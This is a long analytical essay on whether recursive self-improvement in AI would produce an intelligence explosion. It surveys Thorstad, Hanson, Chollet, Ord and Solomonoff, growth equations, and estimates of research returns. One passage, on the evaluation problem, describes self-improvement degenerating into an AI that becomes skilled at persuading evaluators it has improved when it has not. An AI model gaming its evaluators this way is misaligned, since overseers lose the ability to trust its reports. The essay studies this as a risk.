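His evidence for falling recalcitrance was Moore's law combined with advances in software. If roughly constant human effort had been doubling computers' capacity every eighteen months, each doubling must have been getting relatively easier. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant. According to the economists he cites, the semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going by spending vastly more on research as research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, which would mean that recalcitrance was rising.

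Bostrom also suggested specific ways improvement might suddenly get easier. Engineers might simplify the first brain emulation so that it runs faster, give an AI far more to read, or buy it more hardware. A lone programmer might find the one missing insight. Thorstad grants that the first three could happen but sees no reason to expect them to make a machine superintelligent, and he treats the missing insight as a bare possibility. On reading, he remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. That comparison isn't quite fair, because no single person has read the whole library, but he is right that a machine can improve by reading everything only once.

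### One machine or a whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the subject in a series of posts on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Both expected machines to overtake people eventually, but they disagreed about whether it would happen suddenly and in one place.

Yudkowsky argued that the history of human progress is a poor guide to AI progress, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to redesign their own brains. Science has transformed the world, but scientists still think with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would be able to use its discoveries to improve its own thinking. He argued that a few deep insights might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, and that a single project could then go from unremarkable to more capable than the rest of the world combined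 before anyone could catch up.

Hanson replied that the economy already improves itself. People use tools to make better tools and computers to design better computers, yet no firm has pulled far ahead of all the others, because most progress comes from many small innovations that spread through trade and copying. He thought intelligence likewise depended more on a large body of accumulated knowledge than on a few brilliant ideas about architecture. An AI project that tried to produce all that knowledge alone would fall behind projects that bought and borrowed from one another.

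Hanson's argument counts against a *local* explosion, but a broad one could still lead to superintelligence. He thought that growth had jumped to a much faster rate with farming and again with industry, and that brain emulations might bring another jump, after which the world economy could double in weeks. If thousands of firms sell each other AI that helps to build better AI, that is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense that Ord uses, even though no single machine is improving itself.

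In a commentary on Chalmers, Hanson came closer to denying that an explosion is necessary. He complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because other kinds of growth would lead to AI++ anyway. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture was also developing. Chalmers answered that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, which might be enough for AI+ but is nowhere near the gap between a person and a mouse. He thought economic and cultural growth was more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to close that gap within centuries either.

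This is about as close as Chalmers comes to saying that superintelligence needs an explosion, but his claim is about how long superintelligence would take, and he concedes that slow growth might eventually produce it. His reply also covers only improvements to people and their societies. Human engineers can improve machines at a faster pace than the Flynn effect.

### How much growth does an explosion need?

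Thorstad objects more generally that fast growth often doesn't last. Most believers in an explosion expect machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which requires growth that is both very fast and sustained. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, presented a model in which it would become infinite on that date. By 2019, the United Nations was projecting that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

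One reason to expect AI progress to slow is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He argues that handing the research to AI wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers.

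Research does seem to have diminishing returns, but progress will still speed up if each improvement in AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and find that automation can outweigh the rising difficulty. Diminishing returns therefore make an explosion harder but not impossible, and how strong they are in AI research is an empirical question.

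Thorstad's next worry is bottlenecks. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would run only ten times faster. The remaining tenth might include chip factories, mines and power stations. A tenfold speedup would still fit a century of research into a decade. This kind of bottleneck limits how fast AI improves, but not how good it can eventually become, so it may turn an explosion into a gradual rise to the same level.

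He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, researchers found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

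Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that for any measure of intelligence on which his own argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. This dependence on scale weakens Thorstad's evidence, but his opponents still have to say what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean.

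Thorstad softened his position slightly between his 2022 working paper, where he called the growth assumptions implausible, and the published version, where he calls them undersupported. In the published version, he mainly argues that defenders of an explosion bear the burden of proof and haven't produced the extraordinary evidence that such an extraordinary claim requires.

*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) tries to meet this challenge by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also presents evidence that the strong growth assumptions are plausible for machine learning, along with a mathematical model of when such growth would occur.

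Retreating to a weak version doesn't answer Thorstad. In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complained about unnamed people who say that AI will improve but needn't accelerate or end up orders of magnitude beyond humans. He called that "an entirely different claim". He is right, but that claim is more interesting here, because if AI could go far beyond people through progress that was fast but not accelerating, it would do so without an explosion.

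The evidence about machine learning is a better answer than one remark about Turing because it records growth in the field itself. But the calculation assumes that AI research labour rises in step with effective compute. One reader objected that running two copies of an AI isn't like hiring two different researchers. Kirk-Giannini replied that a laboratory that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker people, while one that could duplicate a talented engineer called Ava would get someone equally good every time. The reader agreed about the first few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with a single set of blind spots. Kirk-Giannini accepts that the assumption isn't true by definition, but remains confident that it is about right. So the paper offers the serious evidence that Thorstad complained was missing, but doesn't prove that the growth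 would last.

Even if Thorstad is entirely right, superintelligence may still come. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, and says diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. That might be enough to meet the less demanding definitions of superintelligence. To rule out the more demanding ones, he would need to show that progress stops, but most of his evidence is about progress slowing down.

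### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, attacked the idea of intelligence behind the arguments in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is always adapted to particular problems in a particular environment.
2. What a mind can achieve depends on its body, tools, education and culture as well as on its brain.
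3. So a better brain in the same surroundings soon stops achieving more.
4. So a machine can't set off an explosion just by redesigning its own mind.

Chollet doubts that a machine slightly cleverer than a human could design something more intelligent than itself, partly because no human has ever done so single-handedly. In his view, civilisation builds such things over generations. A child who grew up without any human culture wouldn't become a scientist, however good the child's brain, and most people with extremely high IQs lead fairly ordinary lives. He adds that science already improves itself by producing better instruments and methods for research, yet it advances at a roughly steady rate while the number of scientists grows exponentially.

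Five years earlier, Chalmers had replied to commentators who raised similar points about bodies and culture. If intelligence needs a body, engineers can put the AI in a robot. If it needs a society, they can surround the AI with other intelligent systems, or simulate the whole environment along with the brain. This would take more resources, but he thought the rest of his argument would still hold.

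This answer is convincing about what is possible, but less so about speed. A robot biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, and a simulated laboratory can't contain facts about biology that nobody has discovered yet. An AI that needed new facts from the world could think a thousand times faster than a human scientist and still spend most of its time waiting for results. The delay would matter less in mathematics or programming, where a machine can check most of its work by computation alone.

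Chollet's objection is strongest against Yudkowsky's lone machine, which has to improve faster than everything around it. It is much weaker against Hanson's economy, where the tools, firms and stock of knowledge all improve together. If civilisation really designs new minds, it could design a superintelligence the same way, through the work of many people and machines over a long time.

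## When does self-improvement explode, and where could it stop?

Whether a self-improvement loop explodes depends on how much faster progress gets as the AI gets better. Researchers often model this with one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the AI's ability on some numerical scale, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. When ability doubles, the rate of progress stays the same if p is 0, doubles if p is 1, and quadruples if p is 2. If p is negative, progress slows down as the AI improves. In Bostrom's example of a machine that does all its own design work, p is 1 if every improvement is equally hard, and 2 if each improvement becomes half as hard when the machine's intelligence doubles.

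If A starts at 1, k is 1, p is 2, and time is in years, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). Ability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months, and 1,000 about nine hours before the end of the year. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into one year. At t = 1 the denominator is zero and A is infinite, which is a mathematical singularity.

Lower exponents give much tamer results from the same start:

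| Exponent p | A after t years | Time to reach 100 | Does A become infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | About 5,000 years | No |
| 0 | 1 + t | 99 years | No |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 18 years | No |
| 1 | e^t | 4.6 years | No |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.99 years | Yes, after 1 year |

If 100 counts as superintelligence, every row reaches it, even the one where progress keeps slowing down. So in this equation superintelligence doesn't require an explosion, although it could take very long without one. But this result is inevitable because the equation has no ceiling, so diminishing returns can slow A's growth but never stop it. Ord points out that this is just a by-product of using a power of A.

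Even the steady growth in the second row could look sudden. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes Yudkowsky's idea of machine intelligence rising at a constant pace from far below ours. People barely notice differences between machines that are all much less intelligent than they are, so nothing seems to happen for a long time. Then the machines cross the fairly narrow human range and keep improving.

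The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, derived an exponent of 2 from fairly modest assumptions. He assumed that computers do the research, so the world's knowledge grows at a rate set by its total computing power. If knowledge makes each computer proportionally faster, knowledge grows exponentially. If it also makes computers proportionally more numerous, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and the result is a singularity. Moravec had started from a much stronger assumption, that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He weakened it because new ideas often make old ones obsolete, and was surprised that the weaker assumption still produced a singularity.

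Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then tried exponents closer to 1. At 1.1 the singularity comes after 10 years instead of one, and at 1.01 it comes after 100. It comes later as the exponent falls, and disappears only when the exponent reaches exactly 1. After one year, an exponent of 1.01 has multiplied ability by 2.73, while ordinary exponential growth has multiplied it by 2.72. Nobody can measure AI's ability anywhere near precisely enough to detect that difference, so someone watching the early stages would have little hope of telling the two cases apart.

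### Faster than exponential but never infinite

When dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that other kinds of growth can be faster than exponential without ending in one. His main example is dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The proportional growth rate is then log A, which keeps rising, but slowly, by about 0.69 each time A doubles.

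If A starts at 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, the next 0.41, then 0.29, then 0.22. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum still grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does, so A cannot double infinitely often by any fixed date. In the squared case, the doublings took 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, shrinking quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to one year.

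Growth at a rate of A log A is still frighteningly fast. Ability is 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four. People living through those four years would probably not be reassured that the curve has no vertical asymptote.

Ord describes one way this kind of growth might arise. Each AI researcher might become slightly more productive as the research community grows, because there are more colleagues to learn from. If each researcher's output is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, total output is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil made much the same argument in 2003, in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He preferred this form because he couldn't see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". That same year, Moravec found that a nearly identical formula gives no singularity,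 but that squaring its logarithmic factor produces one.

The range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in this kind of model. Ord admits that progress could easily fall below that range if researchers duplicated one another's work or if ideas got harder to find. He would have considered the range a minor point if the equations didn't also leave something out.

The example does show how easily people can misread a trend. Suppose a company reported that its AI's ability had grown by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The standard equation would suggest growth towards infinity. Ord notes that if the pattern continued for ever, ability would still be finite at every point in time. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on the whole future of the curve, so past data can't settle the question without a strong assumption about the formula.

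### Generation time

All these equations treat progress as continuous, as if a slight improvement in an AI immediately made its research slightly better, but a real loop moves in steps. Ord compares it to the howl of feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length.

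The steps in AI research are usually much longer. The generation time, or the time one round of improvement takes, depends on what the AI is improving. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Designing a better pretraining run, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds, but improving the scaffold without improving the model will probably stop helping quite soon.

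If the squared rule is applied in steps instead of continuously, each generation adds the square of its own ability, so A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very quickly but never becomes infinite, because each step adds a finite amount to a finite number. If a generation takes a year, A is only 2 when the continuous version becomes infinite.

A singularity can come back if the generations get shorter. Ord proves that when progress comes in steps, ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

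- The generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited period.
- The gains have an unbounded sum, so that ability eventually passes every level.

He names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner can never finish a race because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on forever. The runner does finish, because the ever shorter times these steps take add up to a finite total.

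Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the next value has more than 600 digits. There is still no singularity, because the times add up to infinity. Now suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. A then reaches infinity after about 101 years, although after 90 years it has grown by only about 225.

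The singularity comes from the generations getting shorter, and the size of each gain hardly matters as long as the total keeps growing. *What Improves, Who Drives It* adds a practical reason to treat gain size and generation length separately. Its roadmap for recursive self-improvement notes that a larger gain in one generation needn't make the next one shorter. A much better model might take just as long to train, and longer to test.

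Reports on AI progress more often give doubling times, which combine the generation time with the gain per generation. A loop that doubles ability in one month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two. If the gains keep getting bigger, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays at six months, and then there is no singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

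He thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. One reason is that even the fastest artificial researchers have to wait for their experiments, which tend to get larger, as Genewein and colleagues note. Any minimum generation time, even a millisecond, would make a mathematical singularity impossible.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modelled shrinking generation times decades before today's debate. In Ord's simplified version, AI does the research that keeps Moore's law going, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, then a quarter. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 4, so computers in the model become infinitely fast at the end of year 4.

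Now suppose that nobody, however clever, can get a new generation of chips into use in less than three months:

| Computer speed | Reached with no minimum | Reached with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 4 times | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 8 times | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 16 times | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 32 times | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 512 times | Year 3.99 | Year 5 |
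| About 1 million times | Two minutes before the end of year 4 | Year 7.75 |

With the minimum in place, computers are 32 times faster at the end of year 4 and then improve 16-fold every year. From that point growth is exponential, and its rate no longer rises. A million-fold improvement still takes less than eight years, compared with forty at the original pace of one doubling every two years. Most people would call this an explosion, even though it contains no mathematical singularity.

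*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out the original model in two equations, which also include money. The cost of computing halves every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and faster as artificial researchers join them. How fast they join depends on spending. If a year's budget would buy enough machines at the starting price to match the whole human computer science community, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore adds only about seventeen years, because machines become much cheaper in the meantime.

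Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. The weak point here, he wrote, was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since that had always depended on new technologies. He called infinity "a bit high" but thought it very likely that the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He compared the effect to presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year.

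Hardly anyone since has taken the infinity literally either. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and finds few if any believers in the one where progress becomes infinite. He mentions one possible exception, a physicist's theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe. He argues that a singularity doesn't discredit a model. Newton's theory of gravity also has singularities, and they only mark where the theory no longer applies.

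That seems a fair defence, provided the model is accurate until it breaks down. Ord adds that such a model could be right only briefly and still be right over a huge range of ability, because most of the growth happens in that time. In the table above, the version without a minimum is exactly right for the first 3.75 years and badly wrong three months later. Whether it was useful depends on whether anyone could have predicted the three-month minimum.

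### How high the ceiling is

Ord finds one sequence of events particularly plausible. AI ability first grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, ability approaches some upper limit and flattens. The minimum generation time and the maximum ability are separate limits, so knowing one tells you very little about the other.

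You can add a ceiling to the growth equation by subtracting a term that starts out negligible and grows until it cancels the feedback. One example is dA/dt = A² − A³/10, where A is ability, human level is 1 and superintelligence is 100. Starting from human level, ability at first grows at a rate of 90% a year. After about a year it reaches 5 and is growing at 250% a year. It passes 9 less than four months later, then levels off just under 10. Feedback drives a rapid, accelerating rise that stops far short of superintelligence. If the ceiling applied only to the machine's methods, a team of human engineers who added one unit a year would overtake the machine within a decade and reach 100 within a century.

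Several of the possible ceilings are too high to keep a machine from outthinking a person. Physics limits how much information matter can store, but Sandberg puts that limit at around 10^43 bits for a one-kilogram object a metre in size. Ord notes that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, so a mind that needed the energy of the whole galaxy would have to wait a very long time for it.

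Genewein and colleagues describe an unreachable upper limit on intelligence itself. They use a measure proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by its average performance over every task a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. This measure has a maximum score, so intelligence measured this way cannot grow to infinity. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the maximum by considering every computable explanation of what it has seen, favouring the simpler ones, and picking the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it, but the cruder approximations need explosively growing computing power to make steady gains.

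Even AIXI would have to learn about the world by observing it. Genewein and colleagues list further limits on any superintelligence, such as the time it takes to build things, the limited precision of measurements, and problems that no program can solve. They concede that these limits don't help predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Some are also less strict than they sound, because a problem that is practically impossible to solve perfectly often has a good enough approximate solution.

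More ordinary limits might stop an explosion early. Ord suggests that the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible mind. Training data may lack information that people rarely write down, such as how a particular workshop or family operates. The first AI may also pass on a weakness to its successors. Two explosions that began with different systems could therefore end at quite different levels of intelligence.

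Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, proposes one ceiling of this sort. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, so they inherit concepts such as force and causality that people took millennia to work out. Lerchner suspects that models may be able to recombine these concepts but not go beyond them. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but only on science from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. They may be right, but the test is hard, because no human born before Newton managed it either. Physicists took more than two centuries to get there, and they had many new measurements to work from.

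According to the same report, AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Software runs faster on better computers, and engineers can copy it perfectly and share what one copy learns with all the others. These advantages are a good reason to doubt that AI's limit is exactly at human level, but a weaker reason to expect any one explosion to reach superintelligence, since the AI might stall when it is far above us in some abilities and still below us in others.

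### Growth that doesn't make AI smarter

An explosion could also happen in a quantity other than intelligence. In the growth model by Davidson and colleagues, A is computational efficiency, or how much AI labour the same computers can supply. Ord calls explosive growth in A an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. A thousandfold rise in A means a thousand times as many artificial researchers, each no cleverer than before. Solomonoff's equations likewise measure the size of the research community.

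Modelling efficiency is a sensible choice because it is much easier to measure than intelligence. Ord also regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could spend part of its effort on raising its intelligence and presumably would if that worked better. But nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself this way. A thousand extra researchers might produce a superintelligence, but not if they all get stuck on the same problem.

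Solomonoff thought that results would grow more than in proportion to labour. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that human scientists work together badly because they must put everything into words, while the parts of one large machine could share their thoughts in full detail. He preferred "two experts in the same head" to two in the same room. If he was right, an efficiency explosion would also be partly an intelligence explosion.

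A measure can even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. One example is the average number of tasks a system completes before it makes a mistake. At 90% reliability it fails once in ten tasks, at 99.9% once in a thousand, and at 100% never, so the average becomes infinite. Ord explains this with a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The infinite average is likewise an artefact of the chosen measure, because the system's reliability has only gone from nearly perfect to perfect.

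This matters for one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the longest tasks AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. The system might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and other systems might solve far harder problems with far less computing power.

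As with chess ratings, whether progress is accelerating depends partly on the scale, so the accelerating rise that people worry about may appear on an ordinary scale but not on a logarithmic one. A mathematical singularity, which hardly anyone expects, would appear on both, because when a number becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

### The evaluation problem

Improving an AI requires a way to tell which version is better. In chess this is easy at any level, because two programs can play each other and the rules determine the winner. A program can therefore become superhuman without a superhuman teacher. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a comparable test exists for general intelligence. It would have to provide detailed feedback quickly, cover nearly every kind of task, and keep working after the AI had overtaken its designers. They call this the evaluation problem, regard it as unsolved,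 and warn that without a solution self-improvement could stall or degenerate.

Self-improvement stalls when evaluators can't tell which successor is better. Suppose a laboratory's AI produces ten candidate successors, one of which gives slightly better strategic advice than the rest. If the evaluators can't recognise the better advice, their choice is no better than random, and the average gain is zero. A worse outcome is degeneration, which happens when the evaluators prefer whichever advice sounds most convincing. Each generation will then be more convincing than the last, and after twenty generations the AI may be extremely good at persuading people that it has improved, even if its advice hasn't.

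AI can speed up evaluation by writing new tests or pointing out mistakes to a human reviewer, but somebody still has to check how well the AI judges. Another approach is to require proof that a change is an improvement. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical "Gödel machine" that rewrites its own code only after finding such a proof. It would never adopt a change that only seemed to be an improvement, but it needs a complete description of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that it may be unable to prove some real improvements.

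A computer can check every step of a suitably written mathematical proof, which is probably one reason why AI has advanced so far in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues include among its recent achievements a proof about how the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite-time singularity. A computer can also check whether a program runs faster. Ord suspects that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

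In many other fields, people can eventually judge work by its results, such as whether a bridge stands or patients recover. They can judge superhuman advice this way without understanding it, if they are willing to wait. Evaluation then limits the speed of the loop more than its final height, because a generation can't be shorter than the test that decides whether it was an improvement. If it takes five years to find out whether an AI's economic policy was wise, a loop that depends on the answer can run only twice in a decade, even if the AI wrote the policy in a second.

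Some work can never be clearly graded, because nobody can rerun history to see how the alternative would have turned out. This is one way to get the lopsided explosion that Chalmers allowed for. AI could improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, without a mathematical singularity, and still fall short of superintelligence because it remained mediocre at diplomacy.

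## Would AI that does AI research set off an explosion?

AI research is a likely place for a self-improvement loop to begin, because it happens almost entirely on computers, and a computer can check much of the result. For example, it can measure whether a new training method reaches the same test score with half the computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own researchers work. They think AI may well take over this work before most other jobs. The paper's 22 authors, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that squeezes years of progress into months or less.

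### A model of research

Economists often model research with an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = cL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work the same computers can do. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, because many of them try the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is also 0.6 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a third every time efficiency doubles.

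As long as people do the research, L grows only when laboratories hire. Once AI does all of it, labour equals computing power times efficiency, or L = KA, where K is the amount of compute. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting KA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = cK^λA^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier growth equation, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. If compute stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), because the extra researchers raise it by a factor of 2^λ and the harder problems lower it by a factor of 2^β. So growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

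Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months:

| β | What growth does | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Accelerates | 7 weeks | 2.9 years |
| 0.6 | Stays exponential | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | Slows down | 21 months | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient, so every row ends with the same thousandfold increase in AI labour. If that is enough for superintelligence, the laboratory gets there even when each doubling takes longer than the last, though about seven years later than it would with an explosion. The gap is much larger for twenty doublings, which take 3.6 years in the first row and 50 in the last.

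### Estimating the returns

Requiring λ to exceed β is the same as requiring λ/β to exceed 1. Many papers call this ratio r, or the returns to research, but they don't all define r the same way, so values from different papers may not be comparable. Chan and colleagues count only labour as an input, because they want to know what happens when the stock of chips barely changes. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied chips, farming and drugs, measured total research spending, which also pays for equipment. Counting every input gives a higher r than counting labour alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses three different r's, only one of which resembles λ/β.

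Researchers estimate r from the years when people did nearly all the work. If labour and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, a field that triples its researchers every year and also triples its efficiency has an r of 1. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

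| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in software, compared with growth in research inputs | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
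| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, so the historical evidence somewhat favours an explosion, but most of the ranges also include values at which the loop would fizzle out. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. That count depends on where the field's boundary is drawn, and it omits people who contributed to progress in language models without writing a paper about them.

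A more serious problem is that computing power was growing fast throughout the period. Some ideas help much more at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when a laboratory has a great deal of compute and fairly small ones when it doesn't. If an estimate treats such gains as the researchers' work, it will be too high for a laboratory whose supply of chips has stopped growing. Estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run. Chan and colleagues also point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, so the true r could be higher if AI gets smarter as well as more numerous.

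They use Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how fast an explosion might go. Averaged over three subfields of AI, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes five weeks.

That calculation uses an oddly high λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, even though the exponent is supposed to allow for wasted effort. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio stays the same, the difference falls from 0.39 to 0.17, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of one and a half. Two researchers could therefore agree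 on r and still disagree by years about how long the speed-up would take.

### Whether the chips run out

The AI workforce could be huge from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would be enough for 20 million artificial researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

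Those 20 million researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. This suggests that even clever researchers can't do without experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked in 2025 whether this need for compute would prevent an explosion. The answer depends on how big the experiments have to be. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for a hundred experiments a month, each 1% the size of its largest training run, and then discovers an algorithm that is twice as efficient. If small experiments are still informative, the laboratory can now run two hundred of them. But if it also uses the algorithm to train a model effectively twice as large, and useful experiments must stay at 1% of that size, it can still run only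 a hundred. Better algorithms then never relieve the shortage. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data to mean that software alone couldn't produce an explosion in this second case.

Nobody outside the laboratories knows which case is closer to the truth. Small experiments can be misleading, because some advances, such as the transformer, show their advantage mainly at large scale. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and a bigger research workforce might learn to do it better.

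Whitfill and Wu also used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. Their estimates range from almost no substitution to fairly easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, then compare the results. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more they'd get done with twice the staff or twice the chips.

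### More workers and better workers

The standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

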